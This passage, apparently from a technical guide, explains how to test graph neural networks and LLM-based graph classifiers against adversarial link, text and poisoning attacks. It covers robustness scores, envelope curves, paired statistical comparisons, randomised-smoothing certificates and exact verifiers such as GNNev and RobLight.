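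Worst-case testing assumes that the attacker knows the defence, because defences do not stay secret. Zheng and colleagues make this point, although their own attackers know nothing about the defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. Adaptive attacks by Mujkanovic and colleagues lowered robustness scores by 40% on average, which shows how much protection can depend on the attacker's ignorance.

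"Practical" is also a matter of degree. The next table compares what each study assumes about the attacker.

| | Ngo and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, injection | Mujkanovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole graph and the training labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the defence | No, except in one version of PR-BCD | No | Yes |
| Can change links between existing nodes | Yes | No | Yes |
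| Can change the graph before training | Yes | No | Yes |

Few outsiders could meet the first condition. Ngo and colleagues' practical attacker can also rewire any target's links, which few spammers could do. An attacker who does not know the defence but can edit the whole graph is not clearly more realistic than one who knows the defence but controls three accounts. A tester should therefore choose each assumption separately, based on the system being tested.

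The two kinds of test support different claims. A practical test can show that a defence reduces the damage from existing attacks that were not designed against it. Claiming that a defence is robust requires the worst-case test. It makes sense to run the practical test first, because it takes little effort and a defence that fails it needs no further testing. The worst case matters more when attackers can learn from their failures. Fraudsters who can open new bank accounts and watch which ones the bank blocks will gradually learn how its filter works, even without a published description of it.

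## Graph models that read text

Cora's usual features record only which words occur in a paper. A language model can read the title and abstract instead. This gives the classifier more information about each node, but an attacker can then rewrite words as well as change links.

### Encoders and predictors

A language model can serve as an encoder, which turns each node's text into an embedding that a GNN uses as features. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, distinguish three approaches. A small language model can compute the embeddings, usually after extra training on the graph's texts. A large one, with billions of parameters, can compute them directly. Or a large model can first write an explanation of each text, which a small model then encodes along with the original. In all three cases the GNN still averages over neighbours,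 so false links can still distort its predictions.

A language model can also make the prediction. In one design, the prompt describes the graph in words. For Ann, it would contain her posts, Ben's and Carla's posts, and a question about which group Ann belongs to. In another design, a graph encoder condenses Ann and her neighborhood into a few graph tokens, which are embeddings that the language model receives alongside the words of the prompt.

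### Noisy prompts and missing text

Typing errors and posts copied to the wrong account add random noise to a node's text. Models that choose from a list of classes in the prompt can also lose accuracy when that list changes, even without an attacker. In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) shuffled the list for GraphPrompter, a graph-token model, on a network of computer products. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.8%. When they put an equal number of unrelated class names in front of the real ones, it fell to 20.9%. The accuracy of LLaGA, another graph-token model, fell less, from 87.4% to 81.9% with the shuffled list and to 77.7% with the unrelated names.

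Outsiders can rarely edit a prompt, so this mainly tests what happens when the operator changes it. Training GraphPrompter with shuffled lists raised its accuracy on shuffled prompts to 76.3% but lowered its accuracy on the original prompts to 74.2%.

The studies in this section test altered text but not missing text, so testers have to design their own tests for missing text. An encoder produces an embedding even for an empty text, so the GNN's input doesn't show that the text is missing. A mask can indicate this, as with missing numeric features, and so can the words "no text available" in a prompt. Short texts also leave the model with less information when part of the text is missing. Instagram profiles in one common dataset average 32 tokens (words or parts of words), while pages in its Wikipedia counterpart average 522.

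### ZeroGAR

*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on graphs that were new to them, without giving them any labels from those graphs. Four are GNN predictors, which match a node's representation to descriptions of the classes. The other nine are language models, of which four receive the graph as text and five as tokens. Models that needed training on graphs were trained on OGB-arXiv, Products or both. The test graphs were Cora, Citeseer, two networks of Amazon books, one of Instagram accounts and one of Wikipedia pages.

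All the attacks took place after training, and the attacker had no access to the tested model. Each attack had three budgets. The link attack changed between 1 and 30 links per target, depending on the graph. The main text attack rewrote the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. A third attack injected new nodes with their own texts, ranging from 30 nodes on Cora to 3,000 on the larger book network.

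The table gives the average relative drop, which is the accuracy lost as a percentage of clean accuracy. The last row is the average of the published figures for the individual models.

| Attack | GNN predictors | Graph as text | Graph as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link changes | 18.37 | 3.10 | 2.45 |
| Injected nodes | 19.22 | 0.69 | 7.01 |
| Texts rewritten by a language model | 8.28 | 21.19 | 20.27 |
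| Word replacement (TextFooler) | 4.1 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

Link changes don't alter the target's own text, so a language model can still rely on it. With five link changes per target on Cora, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 44.1% for GraphCLIP, the best GNN predictor, but only from 65.7% to 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, which received the graph as text.

Some false links may never have reached the language models, because the text prompts listed at most 20 direct neighbours and the Wikipedia pages have 37 links on average. A tester should count how many of the attacker's links appear in the prompt.

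The 21% and 20% drops under the main text attack mostly reflect how many texts the attacker replaced. Under the attack's instructions, the new text had to be as different as possible from the original and fall outside the original class, so a model that read only the node's own text would fail on practically every rewritten node. It would lose about 10%, 20% and 40% of its accuracy at the three budgets, or 23% on average. The two language-model groups come close to this, and Llama lost 8.4%, 18.8% and 38.8% on Cora. If a paper's abstract now describes a different field, changing the prediction may even be reasonable, much as it was in Gosch and colleagues' tests with large link budgets.

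TextFooler replaces single words and tries to preserve the meaning. It causes much smaller drops in performance, and the models that receive the graph as text perform best. But Zhang and colleagues computed the replacements on MiniLM, a small text encoder, and found that they transferred poorly to other models. The small drops therefore do not prove that language models can withstand careful rewording.

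### Averages that hide opposite results

The graph-token group's 2.45% drop under link changes averages losses of about 15% for GraphGPT and 14% for GOFA with gains of 5% to 6% for the other three models. One of those three, LLaGA, had a clean accuracy of 14.8% on Cora, about the same as random guessing among seven classes, so its accuracy could hardly fall. When Zhang, Sheng and colleagues tested a LLaGA model with a clean accuracy of 87.8% on Cora, Nettack lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. Relative drops are therefore worth comparing only between models that work well on the clean graph.

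Stronger language models appeared to be less affected by link changes than a weaker one, but more affected by rewritten text. Vicuna-7B lost 13.1% of its accuracy to link changes and 16.1% to rewritten text. The three stronger models that received the graph as text lost at most 2.3% to link changes, but 22% to 24% to rewritten text. Zhang and colleagues call this a trade-off. It is plausible, since the predictions of a model that processes text better will follow the text more closely, but this comparison includes only one weaker model.

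Language models can also change their answers without an attack, because they often choose words partly at random. When the attacker rewrote 10% of the test texts in one book network, 41% of Llama's initially correct predictions became wrong. Accuracy fell by only 7.6% of its clean value, so many wrong predictions must have become correct. Altered neighbour texts may explain some of these changes, but random sampling is probably the main cause. A tester should either switch off random sampling or run each language model at least twice on the clean graph to measure how many predictions change.

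Two familiar defences did not help consistently on Cora and Citeseer. Replacing the models' GNNs with GNNGuard substantially lowered the GNN predictors' accuracy on clean graphs, and filtering links with the Jaccard method sometimes lowered accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed similarity rules do not transfer to new graphs, where linked nodes may be similar in different ways.

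### Searching for harmful words on the tested model

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used text attacks that replace words while keeping a computed similarity to the original high. The attacks query the tested model and use only the class it predicts. On Cora, the stronger attack lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 87.8% to 46.7% and GraphPrompter's from 67.7% to 41.5%. These losses are far larger than those TextFooler caused in ZeroGAR, probably because the search for replacement words ran on the tested model itself.

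To save computation, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues attacked only a random tenth of the correctly classified nodes and repeated this three times. The scores are consistent with a test set of 542 papers, which would mean about 48 attacked papers per run for LLaGA. The standard error for one run would be about 7 percentage points, which is too small to explain a drop of 41 points but large enough to make comparisons between two attacks unreliable.

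Adding attacked texts to the training data raised LLaGA's accuracy under attack to 67.9% and GraphPrompter's to 49.8%. Adversarial training against link changes was less reliable, and one version lowered LLaGA's accuracy under Nettack from 50.0% to 36.5%.

### Poisoning a GNN that uses a language model

Ma and colleagues tested 24 models, pairing each of eight language-model encoders with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. As a baseline, they used the same GNNs with simple word-based features. They changed the links or texts of four graphs before training and averaged the results over five runs.

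Most language-model encoders made the GNN more robust to link changes. When Metattack changed 20% of the links in Cora, a GCN with word-based features lost 7.9% of its accuracy, while one with embeddings from E5-Large, a small language model, lost 4.5%. But on PubMed, a GCN with LLaMA-2 embeddings lost 16.9%, compared with 14.0% for one with word-based features.

GraphSAGE with TAPE, an encoder that uses written explanations, lost only 0.4% on PubMed. Perhaps TAPE's embeddings identify the class so well that the links hardly matter. A tester can check this by training an MLP on the same embeddings. If the MLP does as well as the GNN, the robustness comes from the text, and the result is little evidence of how the GNN handles bad links.

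The text attacks introduced typing errors, replaced words or rephrased whole sentences. The baseline lost at most 7.9% under these attacks, compared with 15.5% under Metattack. Ma and colleagues conclude that text attacks are much weaker than link attacks, but the budgets were not equal. The text attacks altered only the training texts, which belong to 10% of the nodes, while Metattack could change links anywhere in the graph.

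Altered text improved accuracy in several cases. GraphSAGE with ModernBert embeddings gained 3.4% on Cora when the training texts contained typing errors. Ma and colleagues suggest that a little noise in training can help a model generalise. Some of the smaller gains may be chance differences between runs.

### Changing words and links together

Attacks that change both links and text can do more harm than the results for each alone suggest. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BadGraph, which changes two links and the text of each target after training, without access to the tested model. The table shows accuracy on Cora, in percent. The GraphSAGE model uses embeddings from SBERT, a small text encoder.

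| Model | Clean | Links only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 86.00 | 70.15 | 64.30 | 39.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model as predictor) | 71.85 | 67.03 | 25.55 | 17.03 |

GraphSAGE lost 16 points to the link changes and 22 to the text changes, but 46 to both together. When only one source was damaged, the model could partly rely on the other. DeepSeek-V3 lost most of its accuracy to the text changes alone. These changes steer the text towards another class, so some of the new texts may really belong to that class.

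In the poisoning study, combining attacks on the graph and its texts also lowered accuracy, and the more accurate text encoder lost more. Rephrasing PubMed's training texts after a Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1% with E5-Large, but only from 74.1% to 73.4% with word-based features.

*GRAPHTEXTACK* describes an attack that injects nodes before training, using an evolutionary search to choose their links and features. With new nodes equal to 1%, 3% and 5% of the graph, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.0%, 65.8% and 62.0% on Cora, and from 71.7% to 60.8%, 48.4% and 42.1% on PubMed. Text attacks on existing nodes usually lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Another injection attack was slightly stronger on a Wikipedia graph at 3% and 5%. The search took the new nodes' features from the embeddings of existing nodes, so the experiments did not test what an attacker could achieve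 by writing new texts.

### Designing a test with text

A changed link and a changed word are not comparable units, so a tester should limit them separately. The limits should cover the number of links changed per target, the number of nodes with altered text, the share of words changed in each text, and the number of injected nodes. The tester can then run the attack with links only, text only and both to see whether one kind of damage makes the other worse.

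An altered text can score high on similarity to the original and still belong to a different class. People who have seen neither the original nor the model's prediction should therefore classify a sample of the altered texts, mixed with some unaltered ones because readers will disagree with some of the original labels too. Suppose an attack alters 100 texts and changes the model's prediction for 40 of them. Readers place 30 of the 100 in a new class, and 28 of the changed predictions are among those 30. Only 12 predictions changed among the 70 texts that kept their class, so the attack's success rate is 17% rather than 40%.

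Language models may have been trained on the papers in Cora or PubMed, and perhaps on their labels. A predictor that recognises a paper could classify it correctly even after an attacker has altered the abstract. Ma and colleagues therefore included a graph of computer science papers from 2023 onward. Under Metattack, a GCN with E5-Large embeddings lost 4.2% of its accuracy on this graph, compared with 11.6% for the baseline, so its advantage did not depend on old papers.

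They also trained E5-Large on data that overlapped with the test set by 0% to 100%. More overlap raised accuracy under attack, but the relative drop stayed about the same. This experiment tested only link attacks on one small encoder, so it cannot rule out that a large predictor has memorized the original version of an altered text. Papers from 2023 also predate the training cutoffs of many current models. A tester needs texts more recent than the training data of every model in the comparison, and should report results on old and new texts separately.

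## Scoring the results and reading the pattern

The same predictions can give a model a good or a bad robustness score, depending on which nodes the tester counts. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly on the clean graph. After an attack, it gets 25 of those 80 wrong and 5 of the other 20 right.

### Four scores for one test

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | Correct nodes / all nodes | 60/100 = 60% |
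| Relative drop in accuracy | (Clean accuracy − accuracy after) / clean accuracy | (80 − 60)/80 = 25% |
| Misclassification rate | Nodes that became wrong / nodes that were correct | 25/80 = 31% |
| Entropy | How evenly the class probabilities are spread, averaged over nodes | Depends on the probabilities |

Accuracy after the changes is what an operator would notice, but a model can score well on it just because it was more accurate to begin with.

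The relative drop adjusts for a model's starting accuracy, but it makes models that started with low accuracy look more robust than they are. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both the accuracy and the relative drop.

Both of these scores subtract gains from losses. The misclassification rate counts only losses, so it shows instability that the other two miss, such as Llama's many changed answers in the ZeroGAR tests. However, the rate does not measure clean accuracy, and papers define it differently. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the model first classifies correctly, so their rate starts at zero. Lan and Yuan report a rate of 19.8% for a GCN on Cora before any attack, so their rate must include nodes that the model already misclassified. They also found that the rate rises with the budget and then levels off. Two attacks can therefore look equally strong at a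 large budget even if one needs far fewer changes.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a node with class probabilities $p_k$ it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 2.8 bits when seven classes are equally likely. Low entropy is not a sign of robustness, because a model can be confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives Ann a probability of 0.70 for sport, the correct class, and 0.30 for music. The entropy is 0.88 bits. An attack changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95, and the entropy falls to 0.29 bits although the prediction is now wrong. A tester should report entropy separately for correct and incorrect predictions. If the incorrect ones have clearly higher entropy, an operator can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

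### The envelope curve and the area under it

A single attack at a single budget gives one point. Mujkanovic and colleagues combine all their attacks into an envelope curve, which shows the lowest accuracy that any attack reached within each budget:

$$c(b) = \min_{a,\; b' \le b} \mathrm{acc}(a, b')$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(a, b')$ is the accuracy after attack $a$ with budget $b'$. An attacker who may change 8% of the links can also stop at 6%, so the score at each budget also counts attacks with smaller budgets, and the curve never rises as the budget grows.

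The next table gives invented accuracy figures, in percent, for two hypothetical defences, A and B, under a gradient attack and a search attack at four budgets. The MLP baseline's accuracy is 60%.

| Links changed | A, gradient | A, search | A, envelope | B, gradient | B, search | B, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2% | 80 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 77 | 77 |
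| 4% | 76 | 74 | 74 | 78 | 76 | 76 |
| 6% | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| 8% | 72 | 71 | 70 | 58 | 52 | 52 |

B wins at 4% and loses everywhere else. A paper that tested only the 4% budget would recommend B.

To summarise a whole curve, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the area between it and the accuracy of an MLP:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\right) db$$

RAUC stands for relative area under the curve, $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to that level. Beyond $b_0$, an operator would do better to use the MLP, which ignores the graph, so RAUC leaves out the rest of the curve. Straight lines connect the accuracies measured at the tested budgets.

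Defence A starts 24 points above the MLP and is 18 points above it at a 2% budget. The first strip therefore has an average height of 21 and a width of 2, which gives an area of 42. The next three strips have areas of 32, 24 and 20, for a total of 118. For B, the first three strips have areas of 37, 33 and 20. Its curve then crosses the MLP line at about 6.7%, and the triangle before that point adds 1.3, for a total of 91.3.

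Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the result so that 0% means no better than an MLP and 100% means perfect accuracy. A perfect model would have an area of 40 × 8 = 320 here, so A scores 37% and B 29%.

The area has weaknesses of its own.

- It gives every budget the same importance. If an operator can reliably keep false links below 4%, B's collapse at 8% is irrelevant.
- It depends on how well the MLP was trained. If better tuning raised the MLP to 64%, A's score would fall to 30% and B's to 23%, although neither defence had changed.
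- It can be too high when an attack fails. Both attacks on A did less harm at 8% than the gradient attack did at 6%, so the tester should rerun them. In this case the ranking is safe: even if A fell to 60% at the 8% budget, its area would still be 108.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defences with higher clean accuracy also had larger areas under the accuracy curve, and concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to link changes. Part of this relationship is built into the score, because the curve starts at the clean accuracy.

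For attacks on single nodes, they use the whole area under the curve, without the MLP line. Their attacks break nearly every target within the largest budget, so the area measures how quickly targets break as the budget grows.

A constant MLP line makes sense only when the test changes links. When a test removes or alters features, the MLP gets worse too, so the tester should subtract the MLP's accuracy under the same damage from the GNN's.

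### How certain a difference is

A result can change with the split of the data and with the choice of target nodes. Comparing two models split by split removes the variation that comes from some splits being harder for both. Suppose a defence scores 74, 71, 77, 73 and 75% on five splits, and an undefended GCN scores 72, 68, 75, 72 and 71% on the same splits (all invented). The averages are 74.0% and 71.6%. The defence scores higher on every split, by 2, 3, 2, 1 and 4 points, and a 95% interval based on these differences runs from 1.0 to 3.8 points. Treating the ten scores as unrelated gives a wider interval, from −1.1 to 5.9 points, which would leave open the possibility that the defence is no better.

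Pairing works for target nodes too. If two defences face attacks on the same 200 nodes, only the nodes on which they disagree can separate them. Suppose 30 nodes are correct only under the first defence and 14 only under the second. The first leads by 8 points, and the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 14 - (30 - 14)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 2 to 14 points. If the two defences had scored 60% and 52%, ignoring the pairing would have given an interval of about −2 to 18 points.

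These rules cover most tests:

1. Use at least five splits and report an interval, not only an average.
2. Analyse the differences between models on the same splits and target nodes.
3. Do not treat targets from different splits as independent. In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, five splits with 120 targets each are closer to five observations than to 600. Average within each split first, then calculate the interval over the splits.
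4. Decide in advance which comparisons matter. Among 20 comparisons between equally good models, one will on average look significant at the 5% level.
5. For poisoning, choose the strongest attack on one set of training runs and score it on new runs. Otherwise the envelope may record an unlucky training run as a strong attack.

Even a narrow interval over splits applies only to the graph tested. Five splits of Cora contain the same papers and citations, so they cannot show how well a defence would work on a payment network.

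A tester should also keep the scores for random changes, sparsity and attacks separate. Suppose one model scores 80%, 80% and 20% in the three scenarios and another scores 60% in each. Both average 60%, but an operator who expects attackers should choose the second, while one who faces only careless users should choose the first. The average would also depend on arbitrary budgets, such as the unequal ones in Zhuang and Al Hasan's 2022 study. Doubling the attack budget would change the average even if the model stayed the same.

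### From pattern to diagnosis

Separate scores form a pattern, and the pattern suggests what to test next.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Robust to random changes but not to attacks | Averaging dilutes scattered errors, but a few chosen changes still flip predictions | Make equally many random and chosen changes on the same nodes, then raise both budgets together |
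| Robust to attacks but poor under sparsity | The defence judges links by features or neighbours that are now missing | Remove only features, then only links, and count the links that remain after filtering |
| Robust to every link change, at about MLP accuracy | The model makes no use of the graph | Delete all links, then add many false ones, and compare predictions with the MLP's node by node |
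| Robust to gradient attacks only | The gradients are missing or misleading | Run brute force or EvA on the defended model, and transfer changes from other models |
| Robust only to attacks computed on other models | The attacks were not designed for this defence | Run an adaptive attack |
| Robust to changes after training but not before | The damaged graph leads to bad weights | Swap the weights of models trained on the clean and damaged graphs |
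| Small relative drop and low clean accuracy | The model had little accuracy to lose | Compare it with the MLP and with always guessing the largest class |

The first pattern is normal for an undefended GCN and may be acceptable where nobody has a motive to attack. The follow-up test shows how much the harm from targeted and random changes differs. If two chosen links do as much harm as 20 random ones, a small spam campaign is a bigger concern than a lot of careless linking.

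Similarity filters are a likely cause of the second pattern. A paper with no recorded words shares none with any neighbour, so Jaccard-GCN deletes all its remaining links, which are the only evidence left about its class. If accuracy recovers when the tester switches the filter off for blank nodes, the filter was the problem. If it doesn't, the information may be gone. Training a reference model on similarly damaged nodes can help check this.

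GNNGuard on Chameleon is an extreme case of the third pattern, because it deleted every link. Clean accuracy is the most useful clue to whether a model uses the links. RUNG also came close to MLP accuracy under heavy attack on Cora ML, but it was far more accurate than the MLP on the clean graph, so it used the links while they were reliable. A model that only matches the MLP even on the clean graph adds complexity without any benefit. It would also fail if the features disappeared, so "robust to everything" can only mean robust to every change to the links.

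The fourth pattern points to gradient masking only if the gap between gradient and search attacks is much wider than on an undefended GCN.

Several explanations can apply at once. For example, a filter might both mask the gradients and fail on blank nodes, so the other tests are still worth running after you find one cause.

### What attacks cannot show

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is safe, so attacks give only an upper limit on robustness, while certificates give a lower limit.

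Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly. With two link changes allowed per node, the strongest attack tested breaks 15 of the 80, and a certificate proves that 40 others are safe. The accuracy under the worst possible attack is then between 40% and 65%, because the remaining 25 nodes have been neither broken nor proven safe. A stronger attack would lower the upper limit, and a better certificate would raise the lower one.

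The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that are correctly classified and have a certificate for the given budget. A tester can plot it on the same axes as the envelope curve, but both curves must be for the same model and the same kinds of change.

### Randomised smoothing

Random link changes can do more than test a model. Randomised smoothing uses them to build a new classifier that comes with a guarantee. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, apply it to any GNN as follows:

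1. For every pair of nodes the attacker might change, keep the link status with probability $\beta$ and flip it otherwise. The standard setting is $\beta = 0.7$.
2. Classify the target on this noisy graph.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and predict the class with the most votes.
4. From the votes, calculate a lower limit for the probability of the winning class and an upper limit for the runner-up, with 99.9% confidence.
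5. Find the largest number of changes that could not alter the winner, even in the worst case.

Step 5 is possible because the noise partly hides the attacker's changes. Suppose the model classifies 90% of the noisy graphs correctly, and the attacker adds or removes the edge between one pair of nodes. Before the attack, 30% of the noisy graphs had that pair in its changed state. After the attack, 70% do. In the worst case, all the model's errors occur on those graphs, which are now 7/3 times as common. The error rate then rises from 10% to 23%, and the correct class still wins with 77%.

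Two flips raise the share of noisy graphs in which both pairs have the flipped status from 9% to 49%. If the model is wrong on all of these and on another 1% whose share does not change, its error rate reaches exactly 50%, which is a tie. A 90% majority therefore certifies one change but not two, while a 95% majority certifies four. Wang and colleagues prove that nobody can certify more changes from the same vote probabilities without knowing more about the base model.

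Certifying 15 changes takes a majority of about 99.94%. Even a unanimous vote among 10,000 noisy graphs proves a majority of only 99.91% at this confidence level, so the tester needs more samples. With 50,000 samples, Wang and colleagues certified a GCN's accuracy on Cora at 55% for 5 changes, 50% for 10 and 49% for 15.

This was an important early result, but the noise is extreme. The attacker could change only the target's own links, so the noise was applied to the same links. A Cora paper has about 2,700 possible partners. Flipping each possible link with a probability of 30% gives the paper about 811 false neighbours and keeps about three of its four real ones. At $\beta = 0.5$ the noisy links contain no information, so the smoothed model no longer uses the target's links and its certified accuracy is the same at every budget.

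In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a certified accuracy as trivial if it is below the accuracy of an MLP, because link changes can never affect an MLP. Kipf and Welling's MLP scored 55.1% on Cora with 20 labels per class, as many labels as Wang and colleagues used. None of the three certified accuracies exceeds 55.1%. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues tested only 100 nodes, which makes the standard error about 5 points.

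One improvement is to use different noise rates for adding and removing entries. If the noise adds each possible link with 0.1% probability, a Cora paper gains about three false neighbours instead of 811. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* uses a version of this method, from Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, to certify predictions on Cora against feature changes. It reports certified accuracy separately for added and deleted features, which is more informative than one combined budget.

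Every certificate of this kind covers the smoothed classifier, not the original GNN, so an operator has to deploy the voting procedure to benefit. The certificate also holds only with the stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence per node, up to about two of Cora's 1,896 test nodes in Zhuang and Al Hasan's split could have a false certificate.

### Certificates for poisoned graphs

Smoothing as described above covers changes made after training. For poisoning, Gosch and colleagues divide the links into separate groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. A hash of the two nodes' features decides which group a link belongs to, so adding or deleting one link affects only one model. That model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With 500 votes against 200, the prediction is safe against at least 149 link changes, or 150 if the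 winner also wins ties.

Using more groups allows larger certificates but leaves fewer links in each group. With more than 50 groups on Cora-ML, each group has hardly any links left, and the GNNs become little more than MLPs. Gosch and colleagues found that an earlier certificate based on dividing the graph fell below the MLP line for this reason.

ST-GPA adds artificial links in each group. It trains a first GNN, links pairs of nodes that this GNN confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. With 800 groups, ST-GPA raised the certified accuracy above the MLP line on both Cora-ML and PubMed. It relies on homophily, and creating the links takes too much computation for OGB-arXiv.

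A plain MLP may be too easy a baseline to beat. Dividing PubMed's 44,338 links into 800 groups leaves only about 55 in each, so the artificial links depend mostly on features and labels. A better baseline may be the same procedure without any original links, which would be immune to link changes. If it were as accurate as ST-GPA, the certificate would show only that the method's accuracy hardly depends on the graph.

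### What exact verifiers can handle

An exact verifier decides whether any allowed change can alter a given prediction. If it finishes, no nodes remain undecided, so the upper and lower limits meet. The problem is NP-complete, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of links that might change.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduces GNNev, which checks whether changing a graph's links can change a prediction. It expresses the problem as equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each link that may change and a condition that the model predicts a different class. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and if it proves that none exists, the prediction is robust to the allowed changes. GNNev starts with the last layer and adds earlier layers only when necessary.

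Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, take a different approach with RobLight:

1. Mark every link that may change as unknown.
2. Calculate the highest and lowest value that each number in the network could take.
3. If these limits show that no other class can win, report the prediction as robust.
4. Otherwise, check whether the graph closest to the original among those still possible already gives a different prediction. If so, report an attack.
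5. If neither check settles the question, pick one unknown link, try it as present and as absent, and return to step 2 for both cases.

The table shows what the two tools handled for node classification.

| | GNNev | RobLight |
|---|---|---|
| GNN layers | 3 | 4 |
| Largest graph | Yelp, 45,954 nodes | Citeseer, 3,312 nodes |
| Nodes checked | All on Cora and Citeseer, 1,000 on Yelp | All |
| Changes | Deleted links, a few possible new links, features | Deleted links |
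| Budgets | 1 to 50 on Cora and Citeseer | 1, 2, 5 and 10 |
| Time limit per node and budget | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |

The size of the whole graph matters less than it appears to from the table, because only nodes within three or four steps can influence a prediction. For Yelp, Liu and colleagues chose nodes with at most 200 others within three steps. A well-connected account in a social network could easily have more.

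The limits on new links matter more. GNNev considered one randomly chosen new link into each node, whereas a real attacker could link a Cora paper to any of about 2,700 others. A proof for deletions, or for a short list of additions, does not cover the false links that most attacks add.

RobLight is much faster than GNNev on deletions. For a four-layer GNN that sums the features of each node's neighbours, RobLight settled 10,826 of 10,832 cases on Cora, in 0.2 seconds on average. GNNev settled 8,122 and took 23 seconds on average for those. However, GNNev can check more kinds of change, including changes to features. In a fraud-detection graph from Amazon, Liu and colleagues let only username length vary, between 1 and 10. For a GNN that averages the features of each node's neighbours, this was enough to change the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes they checked.

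RobLight can also calculate the exact number of deletions that each prediction withstands. For the same type of GNN on Cora, Lu and colleagues found:

| Deletions withstood | Nodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 21% |
| 1 | 349 | 13% |
| 2 | 172 | 6% |
| 3 to 7 | 143 | 5% |
| Any number | 1,447 | 53% |
| Undecided after 600 seconds | 17 | 1% |

The 53% is less reassuring than it looks because Lu and colleagues treat citations as one-way links, so a paper without incoming links has nothing to delete and automatically counts as robust. They also count a node as robust if its predicted class stays the same, even if that class is wrong. Certified accuracy counts only nodes that are both robust and correctly classified.

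Exact verifiers can also show how many vulnerable nodes an attack misses. A tester can run brute force on a few hundred nodes of a small graph, allowing only deletions, and give the verifier the same model and budgets. If the attack failed to change many of the nodes that the verifier reports as vulnerable, the envelope curve overstates the model's robustness.
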